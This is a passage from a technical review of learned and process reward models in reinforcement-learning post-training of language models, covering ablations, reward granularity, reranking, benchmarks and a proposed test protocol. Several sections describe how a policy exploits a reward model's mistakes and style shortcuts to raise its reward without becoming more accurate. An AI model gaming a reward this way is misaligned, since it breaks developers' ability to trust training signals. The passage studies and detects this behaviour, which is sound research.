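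| Shared model for policy and critic | 39.4 | Not reported |
| Tie option | 38.6 | Not reported |
| Pairwise comparison | 36.9 | The policy's reward varied much more |
| Critic's written reasoning | 35.9 | The critic declared a tie every time |
| Buffer | 35.4 | The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic ended up declaring only ties |

Without the buffer, RARO did no better than SFT, which scored 35.7%. Removing the buffer lowered RARO's score by 5.9 points, removing the critic's reasoning by 5.4, removing the tie option by 2.7, and removing the shared model by 1.9. The paper calls all of these drops significant, but each score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The drops for the buffer and the critic's reasoning are fairly convincing, but the other two could easily be chance.

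The scores also understate how badly some runs ended, because Cai and colleagues kept the version of each policy that did best on validation problems. A run that improved for 300 steps and then collapsed is scored at its best point. This would explain how a run whose critic output only ties could still score 6.3 points above the untrained model.

In the full version of RARO, the critic's tie rate levelled off at about 70% after about 150 steps. The policy solved only about 40% of test problems, so many of these ties probably involved wrong answers that the critic did not detect.

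The exact values of the tie rewards had little effect on validation accuracy. It stayed between 40.7% and 42.0% as the critic's tie reward varied from 0.52 to 0.60, and between 40.2% and 42.0% as the policy's tie reward varied from 0.2 to 0.6.

These techniques did not fully stabilise training on the poetry task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy and critic rewards oscillated, as did the validation score, although it rose overall. Cai and colleagues leave open whether this was a training fault or a sign that several poetic styles are equally good.

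### One reward at the end or one for every token

A process reward model can score a solution at every token, but Fanconi and colleagues found that this often made training worse. They compared giving one reward at the end of the solution, one every 15 tokens, and one at every token. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Benchmark and policy | At the end | Every 15 tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
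| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |

On MedReason, the differences were within the margins of error. Overall, a single reward at the end was best in seven of the nine settings. The drop to 38.4% was by far the largest and left the policy far below SFT's 70.1%.

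R-AIRL averages the token rewards of each solution, compares that average with the rest of the group and gives every token in the solution the same advantage, so its denser rewards don't identify which step the policy should change. When rewards are less frequent, each one also counts for the unscored tokens before it. The three versions therefore differ mainly in which of the reward model's outputs determine a solution's overall score.

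Averaging over every token gives weight to scores assigned before there is enough text to predict whether the solution will be right. Suppose two solutions have 60 tokens each, and errors are detectable only in the last 10, where the reward model gives each token +2 if the solution is right and −2 if it is wrong. It gives each of the first 50 tokens +0.5 for familiar wording and −0.5 for unfamiliar wording. A wrong solution in familiar wording then averages about +0.08, and a right one in unfamiliar wording averages about −0.08. Scoring only the last token would put the right solution 4 points ahead.

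Fanconi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that dense rewards amplify the discriminator's mistakes. Qwen3-4B may have been less affected because it was already strong on GSM8K. If nearly all the attempts in a group are right, there are few wrong solutions that a scoring mistake could promote.

The published margins of error account only for the choice of test problems, not for variation between training runs. A second run of Qwen2.5-7B with dense rewards might score well above or below 38.4%. The losses with Llama make it unlikely that the whole pattern is due to chance.

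The way a method combines step rewards can make the problem worse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method motivated by a flaw in the usual approach, which values each step by adding up the rewards that follow it. The total includes the reward model's errors, so the policy can exploit steps with mistakenly high scores. R-AIRL averages the rewards instead, but this doesn't remove the errors.

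Frequent rewards can work well when they are accurate. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K without a learned reward model. A program compared the model's steps with those in the reference solution and set the reward to the share that matched. The model reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when only the final answer counted. When the two rewards were mixed, accuracy fell as the weight on the steps fell, from 61.1% at a weight of 0.9 to 49.3% at 0.1.

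Even these rewards had a side effect. On a sample of 45 problems, the model trained only on step rewards missed the reference number of steps by 6.5 on average, and 22% of its solutions had valid reasoning. With only final-answer rewards, the figures were 3.6 steps and 40%. These figures come from the paper's results table and contradict its abstract on both counts. The step rewards included a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference, but this evidently wasn't enough.

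### Warning signs

Learned rewards can rise while the policy gets no better at its task, so a developer has to check them alongside pass@1 on held-out problems. Fanconi and colleagues do the same with the discriminator's accuracy. The tie rate in the last row serves a similar purpose for RARO's critic.

| What the developer sees | If held-out pass@1 is rising | If held-out pass@1 is flat or falling |
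|---|---|---|
| The learned reward rises | The policy is probably improving | The policy is exploiting the reward model's mistakes |
| Discriminator accuracy nears 50% | The policy's solutions may have come to resemble the good examples | The discriminator has stopped giving useful rewards |
| The critic declares almost nothing but ties | The policy may have caught up with the expert | The critic has collapsed |

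Discriminator accuracy near 50% is less worrying with a plain split than in R-AIRL, whose negatives include expert solutions with planted errors. A good discriminator could still recognise those errors however good the policy became, so one whose accuracy falls to 50% has probably failed.

The reward model's ability to rank solutions is not a reliable warning sign. In the run that ended at 38.4%, the reward model had an AUROC of 71.4%, slightly higher than the 69.9% for the reward model that scored only the end of each solution. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that developers should judge process reward models by how they affect the policy's learning, and this case supports that view.

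Measuring held-out pass@1 requires problems with known answers. Two hundred problems are enough to detect a collapse, since the standard error is about 3.5 points when accuracy is near 50%, but detecting a gain of two or three points takes a few thousand. For tasks without an answer check, people or a separate model can judge a fixed set of outputs, as GPT-5 did for RARO's poems.

R-AIRL and RARO also use validation scores to decide which version of the policy to keep, so their published results on mathematics depend on known answers even where the reward does not. A developer without such answers would have to guess when to stop training.

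### What better examples can and cannot fix

Better examples can correct a reward model that favours the wrong features. R-AIRL did this by sorting solutions according to their answers. Examples generated by the policy itself also reduce the mismatch Snell and colleagues suspected. Using a buffer is partly a choice of examples too, since it keeps old failures among the negatives.

Examples collected before training can't include tricks the policy hasn't discovered yet, so a fixed reward model can become outdated however carefully the developer chose its data. Good examples don't make token scores reliable either. R-AIRL used the same rule to build its examples for the runs that reached 85.8% and 38.4%.

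Some failures have nothing to do with the reward model. When Cai and colleagues moved from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one on Countdown, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.7%. Accuracy also fell when they trained with the answer check, from 57.7% to 53.5%, and in both cases the larger model got worse as training went on. They suspect this happened because the software for generating text and the software for training assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

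When a run is unstable, a developer can save time by first repeating it with an answer check as the reward, on a task where answers can be checked. If accuracy still falls, new demonstrations are unlikely to help. If accuracy holds, the developer can next keep the same demonstrations and give a single learned reward at the end of each solution. If that reward still rises without any gain in accuracy, the developer can read the highest-scoring wrong solutions. The demonstrations need to change if these solutions share the expert's style, and the reward model needs newer negative examples if they share a habit that appeared only during training.

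## Testing the reward model on new problems and other models

A policy can become more accurate even when trained on a flawed reward, so its accuracy after training doesn't show whether the reward model learned to recognise good solutions. Researchers test this more directly by using the reward model to pick the best of several answers, applying it to new tasks or other models' solutions, checking whether its score drops where a solution goes wrong, and training a new policy on its scores alone.

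### Picking the best of several answers

Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each test problem from the policies they had trained with R-AIRL and kept the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random pick from the same 16 in 26 of 27 settings, which covered three models, three benchmarks and three reward frequencies. The median gain was 2.5 points. In the one exception, Llama 3.1 8B lost a point on MMLU-Pro.

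The largest gain, 17.4 points on GSM8K, came from the Qwen2.5-7B policy whose accuracy had fallen to 38.4% when it was trained with a reward on every token. Reranking raised this to 55.7%, still 30 points below the single-answer accuracy of the same model trained with one reward per solution. A weak policy has more room for improvement, so the share of errors that reranking removes is a fairer comparison.

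| Policy on GSM8K | One answer (%) | Best of 16 (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward on every token | 38.4 | 55.7 | 17.4 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward every 15 tokens | 67.6 | 78.2 | 10.7 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward at the end | 80.6 | 82.1 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward at the end | 85.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward at the end | 90.4 | 93.0 | 2.5 | 26% |

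By this measure, the 17.4-point gain is about as good as Qwen3-4B's gain of 2.5 points.

A gain over a random pick doesn't rule out the source shortcut either. In the earlier house-style example, reranking raised accuracy from 70% to about 87% even though the reward favoured style over correctness.

Majority voting, which needs no reward model, is a tougher baseline. Fanconi and colleagues compared it with the reward model on solutions from Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, which scored 70.1% on GSM8K with one answer per problem. The table gives the gains in points for the reward model that scores only the end of a solution. In the last column, each solution's vote counts in proportion to its reward.

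| Answers sampled | Majority vote | Highest reward | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

With two answers, a vote can't break a tie, so nearly all the improvement comes from the reward model. With five or more, voting works better than picking the answer with the highest reward, and at 16, adding the reward to the vote gains only 0.8 points. A reward model is therefore most useful when sampling takes a lot of compute, or when answers vary too much for a vote, as in writing.

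Zhang and colleagues also found voting hard to beat. With eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, majority voting averaged 66.2% over seven benchmarks. None of their first reward models did better, whether trained on labels from continuations, a language model or people. The 7-billion-parameter model they released reached 67.6%, a gain of 1.4 points over voting. Perfect selection would have gained 8.5 points, since at least one of the eight solutions was right for 74.7% of problems.

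Jin and colleagues tested the AIRL-S reward model on 64 solutions per problem from each of four language models. It beat Math-Shepherd's reward model by 2.4 points and one built with PRIME's type of reward by 1.4, averaged over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. The researchers call the procedure best-of-N, but by default it adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, so it is a weighted vote. The comparison between reward models is still fair because each used the same procedure, but part of any gain over a single answer comes from voting.

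Another of their comparisons shows that such a gain can reveal little about a reward model. They applied this procedure to the four policies from the previous section's comparison of fixed and updated reward models, and the gains ranged from 5.4 to 6.9 points. AIRL-S had the highest final accuracy, but its gain of 6.0 points was smaller than the gains with the two fixed reward models.

### New tasks and other models' solutions

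Fanconi and colleagues tested transfer by training each reward model, based on either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-4B, on one of three benchmarks and then using it to rerank Qwen2.5-7B's solutions on all three. All 18 combinations of reward model and test benchmark beat picking a solution at random. On benchmarks they weren't trained on, the Llama reward models gained up to 12.1 points and the Qwen3 ones up to 13.0.

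These rewards must therefore reflect something more general than patterns in one policy's outputs on one benchmark. But even the largest gain is below the 15.6 points that majority voting added on GSM8K. All the solutions came from one model that had learned to imitate the demonstrations, so the reward models never had to rank a right answer in an unfamiliar style against a wrong one in a familiar style, which is where the source shortcut does most harm.

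Jin and colleagues also tried a less similar model, the Mistral 7B policy from the Math-Shepherd project. With 64 solutions per problem, their reward model, AIRL-S, raised the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 from 28.6% to 46.6%. The best of three other reward models raised it to 44.2%, so most of the 18-point gain was possible without AIRL-S. They also used the reward models to guide Microsoft's Phi-4-14B in a tree search, which explores several next steps and continues from the most promising ones. With AIRL-S, Phi-4-14B solved the equivalent of one more problem on AIME, two more on AMC and five more on MATH-500 than with the best alternative.

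### Finding the wrong step

A process reward model should also show where a solution goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions and planted one error in each, by swapping an operator or changing a number, but left the final answer unchanged. They counted the error as found if the reward dropped most sharply within one token of it or, by a looser criterion, within seven. The table gives success rates in percent, with the rates expected by chance in brackets.

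| Reward model | Reward on every token, within 1 token | Reward on every token, within 7 tokens | Reward every 15 tokens, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The 65.8% in the first column, where chance would give 12%, is more impressive than the paper's headline figure of 86.1%, where chance would give 56%. Chance is presumably higher for the headline figure because a reward that changes only every 15 tokens can drop in few places.

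Both figures probably overstate how well the reward models find real mistakes. The planted errors are the same kinds as those in the reward models' training data, and leaving the rest of the solution unchanged can create a mismatch with the next step. Fanconi and colleagues show examples of the reward dropping at a policy's own mistakes, but they measured success only on planted ones.

ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, uses mistakes that language models actually made. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models could rank in opposite orders on ProcessBench and in reranking:

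| Source of the step labels | Best of 8, average accuracy (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Zhang and colleagues' data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgements by Qwen2.5-72B | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The reranking scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance, but the ProcessBench scores are far apart. Reranking counts a right answer as a success even if it follows from a wrong step, so a reward model can lose accuracy by correctly penalising that step. Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the published process reward models they examined, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. These models were largely assessing the final answer, even though they scored every step.

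### Training a new policy on the reward alone

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than reranking because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Wu and colleagues froze a reward model they had trained alongside Qwen3-4B-Base and used it to train a fresh copy of the base model on the MATH problems, with no answer check in the reward. The new policy improved substantially on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, and scored close to a policy trained with an answer check.

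This is good evidence that the learned reward reflects correctness, and the frozen reward model performed better than the previous section would suggest. But the new policy started from the same base model as the old one, so its writing resembled the reward model's training examples. An answer check had also sorted those examples. A policy from another model family would be a stricter test.

Scores on fixed sets of solutions are a poor substitute for this test. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give several examples in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. One process reward model withstood deliberate attacks, but a policy learned to exploit it during training. A checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a benchmark, yet it trained better policies.

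### How a benchmark can reward the source shortcut

Benchmarks for reward models can also give misleading results. The mathematics part of RewardBench gives the reward model two solutions to each problem, a correct one written by a person and an incorrect one written by GPT-4. RewardMATH uses the same 500-problem collection but gives the reward model ten solutions to each problem, one correct and nine incorrect. GPT-4 rewrote the correct solution, and language models wrote the incorrect ones.

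*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares reward models on new problems and other models. A reward model succeeds on a problem if it gives the correct solution the highest score. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Reward model | RewardBench, mathematics | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 96.9 | 22.2 |
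| InternLM2, 20B | 95.1 | 34.0 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-o1 process reward model, 7B | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM, 72B | 96.0 | 68.5 |
| AceMath, 7B | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| AceMath, 72B | 97.1 | 68.9 |

RewardMATH is harder partly because it has more wrong solutions per problem, but this can't explain the whole drop. Skywork-Reward ranks the wrong solution higher in 3.1% of RewardBench's pairs. If each of the nine wrong solutions to a RewardMATH problem beat the correct one at the same rate, Skywork-Reward would fail on at most 9 × 3.1%, or 28%, of the problems and score at least 72%. It scored 22%, so RewardMATH's solutions must also be harder to tell apart.

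A likely reason is the difference in style between human-written and machine-written solutions. Liu and colleagues report that RewardMATH's creators found the human-written ones tend to be shorter and less detailed. A reward model could therefore do well on RewardBench by preferring short solutions, without checking the mathematics. Style can also work against a reward model. The Skywork-o1 process reward model did worse than the others on RewardBench but better than most on RewardMATH, possibly because human solutions often leave out the steps it was built to score.

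This evidence is inconclusive because RewardMATH differs from RewardBench in both its wrong solutions and who wrote the correct ones. A cleaner experiment would keep RewardBench's wrong solutions and replace only the human-written solutions with GPT-4's rewrites. Liu and colleagues say only that the difference in style may partly explain the high RewardBench scores.

Rephrasing solutions can also test whether a reward model's scores depend on style. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training a policy with GRPO raised its scores from a process reward model, but 43% of that gain disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's solutions.

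### Training on solutions from many models

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent such preferences by training on solutions from many models. For each of about 350,000 problems, they collected four solutions from each of 14 language models, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. They labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with a reference answer from GPT-4o-mini, then chose six solutions per problem, some right and some wrong, so the same model could supply both right and wrong solutions. They also added short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice questions, because models write more tersely when the prompt contains terse examples.

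This comes closest to testing pooling, the idea from the first section of combining checked solutions from several models. The resulting reward models did well on RewardMATH, but the 72-billion-parameter one beat Qwen2.5-Math-RM, which is the same size, by only 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues also built their own benchmark, in which reward models choose among eight solutions drawn from a pool written by eight different models. Their larger model averaged 69.5% on this benchmark, compared with 68.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-RM and 65.0% for majority voting. Four general-purpose reward models scored 61% to 63%, worse than majority voting.

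Liu and colleagues didn't train a version on solutions from only one or two models, so we can't tell how much of this came from the variety of models that wrote the solutions. They did try changing the base model, the way they chose examples and the training loss, and each changed the average by less than a point. Four of the eight models in their benchmark had also supplied training solutions, so the benchmark only partly tests the reward model on solutions from unfamiliar models.

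The base model's ability may explain much of the difference between reward models. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight Llama and Qwen models without any reward training and found a correlation of 0.83 between their accuracy on MATH and their scores on RewardMATH. A developer who wants to know what a set of demonstrations contributed should therefore compare reward models built on the same base model.

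A reward model that ranks solutions well can still be unreliable at classifying a single solution as correct or incorrect. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the 7-billion-parameter AceMath model accepted 2.0% of incorrect solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. This matters little for reranking, which depends only on the order of the scores, but would matter if a developer used the model in place of an answer check.

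### Small benchmarks

Many of the differences between methods amount to a few problems. One problem counts for 3.3 points on AIME 2024 (30 problems), 1.2 points on the AMC set (83 problems) and 0.2 points on MATH-500. The standard error is about 7 points on AIME at 20% accuracy, 5 points on AMC at 60% and 2 points on MATH-500 at 80%.

This noise remains when the benchmarks are averaged, because AIME counts as much as the larger sets. One AIME problem changes the average of the three by 1.1 points. Jin and colleagues' reranking test uses four language models, so one extra AIME problem solved by one of them raises the overall average by 0.28 points. Five such problems would account for the whole 1.4-point lead over the PRIME-type reward model.

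The AIRL-S policy's three-problem lead over PRIME's on AIME is no more reliable. Even if the AIRL-S policy solved every problem that PRIME's did and three more, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, so chance could easily explain the difference.

R-AIRL's results on AIME are even less informative, because Qwen3-4B scored below 5% with every method. SFT scored marginally higher than the other methods on AIME 2024, with 3.45%, and R-AIRL with a reward every 15 tokens scored highest on AIME 2025, with 4.30%. R-AIRL's success on school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions may not extend to problems this hard.

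### Why results from Qwen models need a control

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. This is a weakness because some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports an improvement of 19.4% on the same benchmark from a meaningless prompt, without any training.

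Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. If a token's probability can change by at most 20% of its current value, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, and since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping never stops it from rising. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems in code, which is associated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of such solutions rose from about 65% to more than 90% under uninformative rewards.

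Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before the experiment. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Later work questions whether clipping can explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the policy's output is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with random tokens and trained OLMo-2, a fully open model, with random rewards. The results depended sharply on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The paper concludes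 that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce. Other model families may therefore need the same control as Qwen.

Whatever the cause, an improvement over the untrained model doesn't by itself show that a reward was informative. Wu and colleagues' new policy was a Qwen model, tested on three benchmarks that included MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Training it with random rewards as well would have shown how much of the improvement came from the reward model. Comparing two rewards on the same starting model is safer, because both policies can benefit from the same effect.

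Some Qwen models also tolerate wrong rewards unusually well. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 72.0% when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. A reward model that makes many mistakes could therefore look adequate with Qwen and fail with Llama. R-AIRL's results hint at this. Its best form beat SFT by 14 points with Llama on GSM8K, but its only two losses to SFT, on MMLU-Pro and MedReason, were also with Llama.

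### A minimal test protocol

Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, adding a run with random rewards, and using benchmarks newer than the models. These recommendations and the other problems described here suggest five tests. The first three need no policy training, so a developer can run them before starting the fourth.

1. Prepare four solutions to each of 200 problems: a right and a wrong one in the demonstrations' style, and a right and a wrong one in the policy's style. Measure how often the right solution in the policy's style outscores the wrong one in the demonstrations' style. A result below 50% means that style outweighs correctness.
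2. Rerank 16 solutions per problem from the policy, and 16 from a model of another family. Compare the result with a majority vote as well as a random pick, and report the policy's accuracy with one answer.
3. If the reward model scores steps, test it on mistakes that language models actually made, as in ProcessBench, and report the success rate expected by chance.
4. Train a new policy from another model family on the learned reward alone, using problems that the reward model has not seen. Repeat the run with random rewards and with an answer check. A useful reward should clearly beat the random one and come close to the check.
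5. Measure the final accuracy on at least 500 problems published after the models' training data, and repeat each training run at least three times.

Without an answer check, people must judge the solutions, and doing this for 200 problems may cost too much. The first test is still worth running on 50 problems, because its standard error would be about seven percentage points, which is small enough for the test to detect a strong source shortcut.
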